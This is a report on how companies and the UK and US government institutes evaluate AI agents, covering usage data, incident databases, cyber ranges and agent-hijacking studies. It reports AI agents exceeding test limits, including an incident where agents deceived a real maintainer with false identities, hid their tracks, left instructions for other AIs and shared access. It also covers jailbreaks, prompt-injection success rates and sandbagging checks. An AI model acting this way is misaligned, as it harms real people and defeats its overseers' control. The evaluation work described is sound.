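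An average error rate can hide where the errors occur. If a tenth of refunds go through a new payment company and the agent gets 22% of those wrong, the overall error rate rises from 2% to 4%, even though the rate for other customers is still 2%. Staff can find the problem quickly because the logs record the payment method.

If the agent causes serious harm even once, such as by paying a stranger, the shop stops it until someone has investigated, rather than waiting for 500 checks. To look for wider effects, the shop might compare wrongful refusals between groups of customers every few months. Whenever it finds a new kind of failure, it adds the case to the tests that the next version must pass.

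### What 177,000 tools show

The shop can see everything its own agent does, but a government has no log of what agents in general are doing. UK AISI tried to learn this from the tools that developers publish for agents. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from November 2024 for connecting agents to other software. Developers publish them in MCP servers, small programs that each contain one or more tools.

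In *How are AI agents used?*, a study for UK AISI, Stein (2026) collected servers from the code-sharing site GitHub and Smithery, a registry of such servers. A language model checked 73,338 candidates and kept 19,388, which contained 177,436 tools. Download figures were available for 3,854 of the servers.

The language model then classified each tool by what it lets an agent do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. The model also matched each tool to a kind of work in the O\*NET catalogue of occupations. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning checked 100 tools each. They agreed with the model on 81% of the perception, reasoning and action labels. They also agreed with it on 78% of the broad kinds of work, though they often disagreed with one another about these.

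Software and IT accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business, finance and customer service accounted for 18% of the tools but only 5% of the downloads. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, mainly because of tools that control a web browser or a whole computer. Only 36% of all published tools were action tools, so the rise reflects what people downloaded rather than what developers wrote.

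Download counts can differ from actual use, however. Someone may install a server and never call it, and a company that sets up a new virtual machine every night may download the same server 365 times a year. Tools that run on a remote host may need no download at all. Stein also had download figures only for whole servers, and counted each download as one use of every tool inside. If a server contains 5 perception tools and 15 action tools, an agent that installs it just to read web pages adds 15 action uses to the total. Part of the rise to 65% may therefore come from how developers bundle browser tools. A growing share of downloads also went to general-purpose tools, and downloading a browser tool doesn't show whether the agent used it to book a train or move money.

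The choice of data changes even the simplest result. Stein compares several studies on the share of activity that falls under computer and mathematical occupations:

| Source | What it counts | Computer and mathematical share |
|---|---|---|
| Public MCP tools | Downloads | 92% |
| OpenRouter, a marketplace for models | Tokens | 58% |
| Anthropic's interface for developers | Usage | 52% |
| Comet, Perplexity's browser agent | Queries | 30% |

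Programmers are more likely than other people to install tools from a code registry, so the first figure is probably too high for agents as a whole. Comet is a consumer product, but its users aren't typical either.

Tool counts are more convincing as an early warning. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built a calendar tool into its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The count doesn't measure how much money agents move, but it gives a financial regulator a reason to ask. UK AISI developed the method partly in a project with the Bank of England. The method may not work for long, since Stein expects it to stop being useful if agents write their own tools as they need them. By February 2026, 62% of new servers showed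 signs that an AI agent had helped to write them.

### What developers can see

Developers can see whether and how people use an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Only one stretch of work in a thousand is that long, so the increase reflects the most ambitious uses, not ordinary ones.

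People supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. New users let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which would need more correction. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

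Anthropic also concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with the longest stretches of work in Claude Code, which lasted about 42 minutes. This is weak evidence because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the horizon measures how long tasks take humans. Both figures could be right even if nobody was limiting the agent's autonomy. Anthropic's internal data are better evidence. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, though Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded.

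Anthropic examined 998,481 individual tool calls by other companies' agents that run on its models. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000, looked irreversible. These figures offer limited reassurance because Claude classified the calls and wrongly labeled some as involving a person. Anthropic also couldn't link the calls into sessions or always tell a real action from a test.

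People who supervise an agent also may not be paying attention. Anthropic reported in August that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness by itself. But when the company inserted one clearly dangerous command into sessions with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% of them refused it. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less about the outcome, but a log entry reading "approved by user" is still poor evidence that anyone reviewed the action.

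OpenAI has published similar data on Codex, its agent for programming and office work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared individual customers, organisations and OpenAI's staff. In one week of June, about two-thirds of the outside users never ran two agents at once, while 29% of OpenAI's staff ran five or more at some point. The median OpenAI employee had agents running for a total of 2.5 hours on 11 June. This figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 45 seconds, because OpenAI adds up the running time over a whole day and Anthropic measures each stretch of work separately.

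People are also giving Codex bigger jobs. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, more than 70% of users in May asked for something that would take a person over an hour. The figure is based only on requests, so a user who asks for a day's work and throws the result away counts the same as one who uses it. Usage data also have no comparison group, so unlike an uplift study, they can't show whether the agent helped.

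Both companies publish figures about products they sell, as The Next Web pointed out in OpenAI's case, and outsiders can't check them against the original records. Each company also sees only its own customers. If a user gives up on Codex and moves to Claude Code, OpenAI's data show a lost customer and Anthropic's show a new one, but neither company learns that an agent failed. Johnston and colleagues cite a smaller, independent source called SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions from open-source programmers. Users in these sessions often had to correct the agent, and the work often differed from benchmark tasks.

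### Incident databases

Most usage studies report averages, while incident databases collect individual cases of harm. The Partnership on AI, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, each run one. Rao and colleagues note that each database has its own criteria and that current efforts depend heavily on news coverage. The databases will probably include an agent that deletes a famous company's data but may miss one that miscalculates thousands of small refunds.

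In *Scheming in the wild*, a study funded by UK AISI, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for cases that never reach the news. They searched for transcripts that users had posted online in which an AI system seemed to be secretly pursuing a goal its user didn't want. They found nearly 700 cases of systems ignoring instructions, evading safeguards or deceiving people. Some systems had deleted emails or files without permission.

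The OECD's database covers this study's almost 700 cases in a single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), while another entry may cover one accident, so the number of entries isn't the number of incidents. Neither the database nor the study can give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. If the number of posts doubles in a year when agent use grows fivefold, the failure rate per session may have fallen. People also post what is surprising or funny, and a transcript may leave out the instruction that explains what the agent did.

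Incident reports are still valuable for finding kinds of failure that no one has tested for. One well-documented case is enough to justify a new test, which can then measure how often the failure happens.

### Should companies have to report?

Sharing results would help, as the refund example shows. A small shop that checks five requests a day needs 100 days to collect 500, but twenty such shops using the same agent could collect that many in five days by pooling their results. Many agents depend on the same few models, so a faulty update could affect all of those shops at once, while each would see only one or two extra mistakes. Companies are unlikely to share enough voluntarily. Workshop attendees told CAISI that companies have little incentive to report incidents and some reason to hide them, since a report can invite lawsuits and help competitors.

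Privacy is the most serious objection to a legal duty. An agent's logs may contain medical questions, passwords or private messages. Removing names may not protect users' identities, because the time and details of an action can still reveal who they are. Companies have often promised business customers that they won't share such data. Commercial secrecy is a weaker objection where a report contains only counts, though detailed transcripts could reveal how a company built its agent. Cost matters most for small firms. A bank might easily spare two hours a day to check refunds, but for a shop with three employees, that might be more than the agent saves.

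A badly designed duty to report incidents could also discourage monitoring. A company that checks carefully will find more failures than one that doesn't, so it will look worse if regulators or journalists rank companies by the number of incidents. Reports would therefore need to state how many cases the company checked and how it chose them.

Anthropic argues that it's too early to require particular forms of oversight, such as human approval of every action. It has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but its finding that users approve nearly everything supports the argument. The argument doesn't apply to requiring companies to report what happens.

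The case for compulsory reporting is strongest for serious incidents. They are rare, so reporting them takes little work, and a short description with the model's version and the tools involved would let others check for the same fault without seeing any customer's messages. For routine failures, pooled counts would probably provide most of the benefit, provided companies in the same line of business first agreed on what counts as a failure. Neither scheme would work well for open-weight models if only developers had to report, because developers receive no logs from people who run the models on their own computers. The businesses that use those models would have to report instead.

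## How does the UK AI Security Institute evaluate agents?

AISI tries to find out what a model can do before people start using it, whereas a company can monitor an agent only after that. It has evaluated models since November 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched the institute at an international summit on AI safety. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding paper for the institute, argued that governments have to understand AI better before they can make effective policy on it, and that advances in frontier AI should not catch the country off guard.

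### From safety institute to security institute

AISI is a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no regulatory powers. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, which the government had set up earlier that year with an initial £100 million. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, from February 2024, mentions two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations. By then the institute had begun to test models before their release. Three months later it had more than 30 technical staff and had announced an office in San Francisco, near several of the companies whose models it tests.

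AISI pays less than private companies, but *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing technical talent into government. AISI also funds outside research through an alignment fund it runs with partners, which reached £27 million and announced its first 60 projects in February 2026.

The founding paper had already put both safety and security in the institute's scope. When AISI took its present name in February 2025, ministers said it would focus on national security and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. It then published work on fraud, cybercrime and AI-generated child abuse material. The change was smaller than the new name suggests, because AISI also continued to study loss of control, political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots.

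### Choosing a model and getting access

UK AISI explained in 2024 that in its first year it mostly picked models to test that were likely to match or beat the best general-purpose systems. It also tests open-weight models to see how abilities spread. By December 2025 it had studied more than 30 systems.

To test closed models, AISI depends on agreements with the companies that develop them. It lists voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a memorandum with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft. The developer typically keeps the model on its own computers and lets AISI send it prompts, sometimes before release. The version AISI tests may have different safeguards from the one the public gets.

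In cyber evaluations, AISI often switches off the developer's classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests. If a filter stopped an attack, the evaluators wouldn't learn what someone who got past it could do. Filters can be bypassed. By December 2025, AISI had found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that works on many kinds of harmful request, for every system it had tested. Scores from these tests therefore describe the model without its filters, and an ordinary user of the released product would achieve less.

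A determined attacker might achieve more, though. AISI often can't train a closed model further, doesn't always build a special scaffold and doesn't use as much compute as it could. In one experiment, its staff spent two weeks improving the prompts and tools for a leading model, and the success rate on a set of practice cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold needed about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate. AISI can't spend two weeks doing this for every new model.

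### What AISI tests for

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* divides the work into six areas:

| Area | Examples of what AISI tests |
|---|---|
| Cyber | Finding and exploiting flaws in code, attacking a simulated network |
| Chemistry and biology | Writing laboratory protocols, explaining why an experiment failed |
| Autonomy | Software engineering, simplified AI research |
| Loss of control | Skills for self-replication, deliberate underperformance in tests |
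| Safeguards | How long an expert needs to find a jailbreak |
| Societal impacts | How much a conversation changes someone's political views |

Only some of these tests involve agents. In biology, for example, AISI also asks models open-ended questions and compares their answers with those of people with doctorates. In another biology test, an agent has to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering. By late 2025, agents could find the necessary DNA sequences in online databases even when the instructions didn't name them. They still had trouble joining the pieces in the right order, which a test of knowledge alone would not have shown.

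AISI also tests whether models help people. Non-experts who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the AI group did, which is 2.7 times the success rate.

### From short puzzles to simulated networks

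Most of AISI's cyber tasks are short. The agent has to find a flag, as in Cybench, and a program checks whether the flag is right. AISI rates the difficulty of each task by how much security experience a person would need to complete it, from none to at least ten years. Short tasks are quick to run and easy to score, and evaluators can build enough of them to measure a trend.

In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) criticises the usual security puzzles as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders who watch for intruders. AISI started by adapting public puzzles, then built its own cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several operating systems, a realistic layout and defensive software.

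A range shows whether an agent can carry out many steps in a row. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and the agent succeeds at each one independently with probability *p*. Then

chance of finishing the attack = p^32

At 90% per step, the agent finishes only 3% of its runs. At 98%, it finishes 52%. On a set of short tasks, these two agents would look rather similar. (A real agent can retry a step that failed, so the true difference is likely to be smaller.)

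But each range takes a long time to build. AISI has dozens of short tasks but only a few ranges, so its range results are weak evidence of how an agent would perform on other networks.

### How Inspect runs a test

AISI runs its evaluations in Inspect, software it wrote and released for free in April 2024. An Inspect evaluation combines a dataset of tasks, a solver that works on them and a scorer that grades the result. For the online shop's faulty delivery program, the dataset would contain the instructions and the code, the solver would be the agent, and the scorer would run the 43 hidden tests. To test another model on the same task, the evaluator only has to change the model's name.

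Inspect executes the model's commands in a sandbox, while the model runs elsewhere. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that this limits the model's access to outside systems. The model can still reach those systems if the evaluators have connected the sandbox to the internet, as AISI did for years in its cyber tests.

Scoring depends on the kind of task. For a laboratory protocol, judge models give a mark out of ten, and a mark below five means an essential part is missing. AISI had some of the protocols tested in a laboratory to check that the marks were meaningful. It normally runs each task ten times and computes its error bars from the per-task averages.

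Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect. In November 2024, AISI added dozens of ready-made evaluations to it. Outsiders can examine the software that produced a score even when AISI keeps the tasks secret.

### What the developer and the public learn

AISI tells companies about the weaknesses it finds so that they can fix them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that tests before release have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. The clearest example is AISI's work on safeguards, in which its experts pose as attackers. They needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for requests about biological misuse on one system. On a system released six months later, this took more than seven hours and they had to invent a new jailbreak. AISI attributes such improvements to extra layers of safeguards and more effort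 by several companies. It is hard to know from outside how much AISI's own advice contributed. Other safeguards improved much less, and AISI saw little connection between a model's ability and how well it resisted attack.

AISI can't block a release. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes the institute's role as contributing expertise to standards and says AISI isn't trying to impose requirements on developers.

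The public sees less than the developer does. AISI names the model when it publishes a separate evaluation, as it did for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The *Trends Report* combines results without naming models or companies. AISI also withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks, since an exact description of a biology task could help someone misuse it. Secrecy also keeps the tasks out of training data, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether a task has a loophole or its grader is too lenient.

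### Two years of results

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* appeared in December 2025 and was AISI's first public account of trends across its tests. It covers models released from 2022 to October 2025. The main results for agents are these:

| Test | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% success (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Expert-level cyber tasks | None completed | First successes (2025) |
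| Length of cyber task done half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour (mid-2025) |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour or more | Under 5% success (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Self-replication tasks | Under 5% success (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |

The direction is clear in every row, but some of the labels are imprecise. In one part of the report, AISI describes an apprentice as someone with less than a year's experience, and in another as someone with one to three years. The lengths of the cyber and software tasks are experts' estimates, not measured times. AISI presented its eight-month doubling time for cyber horizons as an upper bound, so the faster estimates that followed don't contradict it.

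The self-replication result, which comes from RepliBench, needs the most careful interpretation. RepliBench tests tasks an AI system would have to complete to copy itself across the internet without help, such as passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power. The figures cover 11 of the 20 tasks, all simplified, and the models did better at getting money and computing power than at installing a copy and keeping it running. A 60% average also doesn't mean a 60% chance of self-replication, because an agent with a 60% chance at each of four successive stages would complete all four 13% of the time, and it would also have to avoid detection. AISI considered the models of 2025 unlikely to succeed in the real world and had not seen any try spontaneously.

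AISI also looked for models that were failing on purpose. It used an automated monitor to check more than 2,700 transcripts from past tests and found none in which a model reasoned about deliberately doing badly. If those transcripts were a random sample, this result would put the true rate of such reasoning below about 0.1%. That limit applies only to models that write down their intention, and AISI acknowledges that its monitor could miss others.

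At the end of 2025, ranges were still too hard for models. In one range with nine flags, models were getting better at the first flag but rarely reached the second or third, even when AISI tested each flag separately.

### The Last Ones

This changed within months. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on the network of a small, weakly defended company. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that the model finished all 32 steps in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 and never finished.

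A later version of Mythos Preview finished six runs out of ten, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few runs, the difference between three and six could easily be chance. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, in three of ten runs, which is stronger evidence of improvement. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones three times.

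AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access to them. This does not show that it could hack a company, because the agent started with access to the test network, AISI had built weaknesses into the network, and nobody was defending it.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. One of them, Zero Energy, represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has three separate groups of Windows machines and accounts, one each for the offices, administrators and research. It has single sign-on and protected internal traffic, and its machines run software that looks for attacks.

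The most important difference from The Last Ones is that AISI did not plant a route for the attacker. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether models can find and use an attack path by themselves. This is closer to a real break-in, but it makes a failure harder to interpret. When evaluators plant a route, they know the task is possible and can count how many steps an agent completes. Without a planted route, an agent might fail because it is weak or because the network is secure.

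The agent began on a computer with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no passwords. It had to obtain the hash, a scrambled form, of the password for the research group's main administrator account. Attackers can often use such a hash in place of the password. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported what happened:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
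| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

A fault in the test system stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). Half of the runs took 15.4 hours or more, so Constantin's (2026) headline, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, makes the attack sound faster than it usually was.

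Twelve successes out of twelve still leave some uncertainty, with a 95% confidence interval of 76% to 100%. But the gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be due to chance. The successes also make Sol's failures more informative, because they show that a model could break into the network.

The agents had to do research to get in. AISI reports that they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The results also depended on a large token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs used a median of 73.1 million tokens, so AISI's earlier cap of 50 million would have stopped at least half of them.

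### How realistic was the attack?

Several test conditions helped the agents. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automatic defences, but no person or AI system responded to alarms, so an agent could work for 15 or 40 hours without anyone disconnecting it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that a Windows feature that protects login credentials was off because it didn't work well with the virtual machines, and that the systems' security updates dated from before September 2026.

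AISI also misconfigured a router in the test. The agents were meant to take over some outward-facing computers first and reach the protected ones from there. The error let them fake connections from inside the network and skip that stage. They still had to break into protected services, but the result doesn't show whether they could have taken over the outward-facing computers. If Sol had the same advantage, the comparison between models is still fair.

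Other conditions probably made the attack harder. Zero Energy had no real users for an attacker to trick, and none of the old equipment and forgotten accounts found in most real companies. It also had none of the cloud services that most organisations use, which could make a real network easier or harder to attack depending on how well they are set up. So the result can't be used to estimate what percentage of real companies GPT-6.2 Astra could break into.

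The goal was also narrow, since a criminal who has an administrator's password hash still has to steal the data or lock the files, ideally without being detected. But the lack of defenders in the test is less reassuring for a company that has good basic security and nobody monitoring its systems at night. The NCSC responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience.

In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI describes a rapid advance since April and says it expects to test other companies' models. It can't express the advance as a number, because the ranges The Last Ones and Zero Energy have no common scale. Going from three successes in ten on an easy network to twelve in twelve on a hard one is progress, but it doesn't give a doubling time. Zero Energy is also already saturated, except in time and cost, so AISI would need another range to measure the next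 improvement.

### Agents act against real people

In July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. They stopped the evaluations and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

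AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, counts 19 actions beyond the limits of the test:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent looked up the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people and left instructions where other AI systems might read and follow them. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

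The 21% is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 does such things, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent and some runs influenced others. One agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. CyberScoop reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also reused access tokens from another agent. Evaluators usually treat runs as independent, which is wrong if agents can leave things for one another on the internet.

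The agents reached the internet without escaping the sandbox, because AISI had deliberately given them access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also disabled the developers' cyber classifiers. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. That can't fully explain the violations, because agents also broke the limits in runs with correct instructions. AISI had assumed that models with alignment training would not need to be told not to deceive people online, so it never gave that instruction.

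AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough. It had a warning a week before the alert, when it published its finding that all five models in its cheating study broke the rules of cyber tests. The agents took their first unsanctioned actions on 25 July, and up to three days passed before anyone noticed. Nobody was watching the evaluation itself, and general security monitoring eventually picked up the traffic.

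### Did the agent think it was a simulation?

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in a simulation to test whether Mythos 5 attacked its targets only because it believed they were fictional. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

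They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that its situation isn't real. This is sensible because a model that invents reasons to believe it is in a simulation could do the same when deployed. Such reasoning also makes monitoring harder, since a monitor that reads it may find what looks like an innocent explanation.

Anthropic published its own analysis of the nine Mythos 5 runs, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day, 23 October. AISI had also said in August that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. The incident also led to a new kind of test. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

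### Safer tests and less realistic ones

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and resumed most evaluation work around 1 October, about two months later. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, cyber horizons grow by about a third in that time.

With help from the NCSC, AISI made three changes. It restricted internet access, and evaluators must now justify it for each test. It introduced real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the limits. It also reassessed how it designs tests, including whether an agent can solve the task by the intended route and how much damage it could do if it tried something else. AISI describes these changes as one phase of a longer programme.

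All three make another incident less likely, but the first makes the tests less realistic, because real attackers can search the web, download any tool and ask strangers for help. AISI hopes fine-grained controls will keep most of the realism. CAISI had chosen a similar compromise for its cyber tests in 2025, mainly to prevent cheating.

The restrictions also make it harder to compare results over time. Suppose an older model solved 40% of a set of tasks with open internet access, and a newer one solves 40% under the new restrictions. The newer model may be no more capable, or it may be much more capable but have lost access to something useful. AISI could find out by rerunning the older model under the new restrictions, if the company still offers it.

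A tightly closed network might also give a model more reason to believe that nothing in it is real. Evaluators could instead imitate the internet inside the sandbox, with invented people and projects, but that takes a lot of work, and a capable model may notice the imitation. Neither solution is complete, because evaluators can't observe how an agent treats real strangers without exposing them to it.

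### How far can a government tester go?

Unlike most other evaluators, AISI tests unreleased models from competing companies, with their filters switched off, on private tasks that the companies can't train on directly. It can also ask the NCSC what a well-defended network looks like and use security information that the government would not give to a private firm. A company testing its own model has better access to that model but can't run its competitors' unreleased ones.

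AISI's coverage is uneven, however. For cyberattacks, it has short tasks, several cyber ranges, studies of compute budgets and three years of results. It has published much less about agents for the other risks. Even its cybersecurity tests concentrate on attack. Ordinary reliability, such as whether an agent handles refunds correctly, is outside AISI's main purpose, so a model that does well in its tests may still be a poor choice for a business.

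The details AISI withholds are a smaller problem for government than for everyone else, because ministers can ask how it built a task, while an outside researcher has to trust its account. AISI has earned some of that trust by publishing its software, the faults in Zero Energy and a detailed report of its own incident. But these disclosures don't let others look for mistakes in its secret tasks and graders. AISI could allow a few vetted outsiders to check them, which would protect the contents and still provide an independent opinion.

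AISI's most serious weakness is that it relies on companies to share their models voluntarily. In September 2026, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take early access for granted. They suggest that it also help build a British industry of private AI testers and lead research on problems such as verifying what an agent has done. That would give AISI something to offer if companies stopped sharing models, but the same few specialists would have to do the extra work.

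Companies can also attach conditions to access. After the July incident, OpenAI said it would review how outsiders test its models, including their requests for internet access. It has good reasons for this, but it also gains more say over how realistic a test of its own model can be. A British law could require access, but companies might then cooperate less willingly and supply only the released product. AISI's most informative cyber results come from models without filters, so if the law didn't cover those models, AISI would still depend on companies to provide them voluntarily.

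## How does the US government evaluate agents?

Like AISI, the US institute can't demand access to a model or block a release. It belongs to NIST, a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and helps industry write voluntary standards. The institute is much smaller than AISI, and since 2025 one of its main tasks has been to assess how far Chinese models are behind American ones.

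### From US AISI to CAISSI

Under President Biden, leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the new US AISI and to follow the government's guidelines on testing, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI, and President Trump's AI Action Plan then gave it work more focused on international competition. CAISI had to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, track which foreign systems people adopt, and look for security flaws and foreign propaganda in them.

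The institute stayed inside NIST, and it still writes guidelines, signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for national-security risks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the institute's current duties. The institute is to focus its security tests on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The list doesn't mention loss of control, which UK AISI studies. The institute also has to promote the industry whose products it tests, by opposing foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome and helping American companies dominate international standards.

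The second renaming changed much less. In September 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports. The order affected even old web pages, such as NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), which introduces the agency's work on AI. CAISI became CAISSI, but the wording of its duties on foreign competition stayed almost the same, with "SI" replacing "AI". Federal documents now use "super intelligence" for any AI, including a shop's refund agent, although the term usually means AI far more capable than people.

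### How easily can hidden instructions redirect an agent?

An agent has to read emails, web pages and files that strangers wrote. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in this data, and the agent follows them instead of doing only what its user asked. This works because a language model usually receives its instructions and data as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them.

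CAISI studied this problem in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, when the institute was still called US AISI. The staff used AgentDojo, a test framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. In each scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, but the data the agent reads contains an attack that tries to make it do something harmful. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had resisted AgentDojo's attacks best.

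AgentDojo's strongest existing attack succeeded in only 11% of scenarios. The staff then worked with red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) from the UK institute to create new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the workspace tasks and tested them on the rest. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker may not need to know much about the setting an agent works in.

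A low attack success rate, like a low capability score, may only mean that nobody has tried hard enough. Developers can train a model to resist published attacks, which will improve its score on those attacks even if new ones still work.

Repeating the attacks also raised their average success rate on five harmful tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attack had a 57% chance on each independent attempt, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly succeed (1 − 0.43^25). Even an attack with a 5% chance per attempt would have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 25. Some attacks must therefore have failed nearly every time, while others succeeded easily.

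An average also gives every task the same weight, however harmful it is. One of the five tasks was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to steal the user's files and demand a ransom. To use invented numbers, if a developer cut the success rate of the email task from 90% to 10% and changed nothing else, the average would fall by 16 points, but users would be hardly any safer. In the study, the theft rarely succeeded, though it would do a lot of damage. Getting the agent to run a malicious program often succeeded, and could let the attacker do almost anything else on the computer.

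The study recommends adapting attacks to each new model, reporting results for harmful tasks separately, repeating attacks wherever a real attacker could, and maintaining shared tests. The staff spent several days repairing faults in AgentDojo, connecting it to Inspect, and adding more serious kinds of harm, then published the improved version. The percentages are for one model from 2024, but the institute used the same approach in its later assessments.

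### A contest to hijack 13 models

A few staff members can try only a small share of the possible attacks. About a year after the first study, CAISI, UK AISI and several AI companies analysed a public contest run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. Some agents wrote code, some operated a computer and others used various tools. Participants found at least one successful attack on every model.

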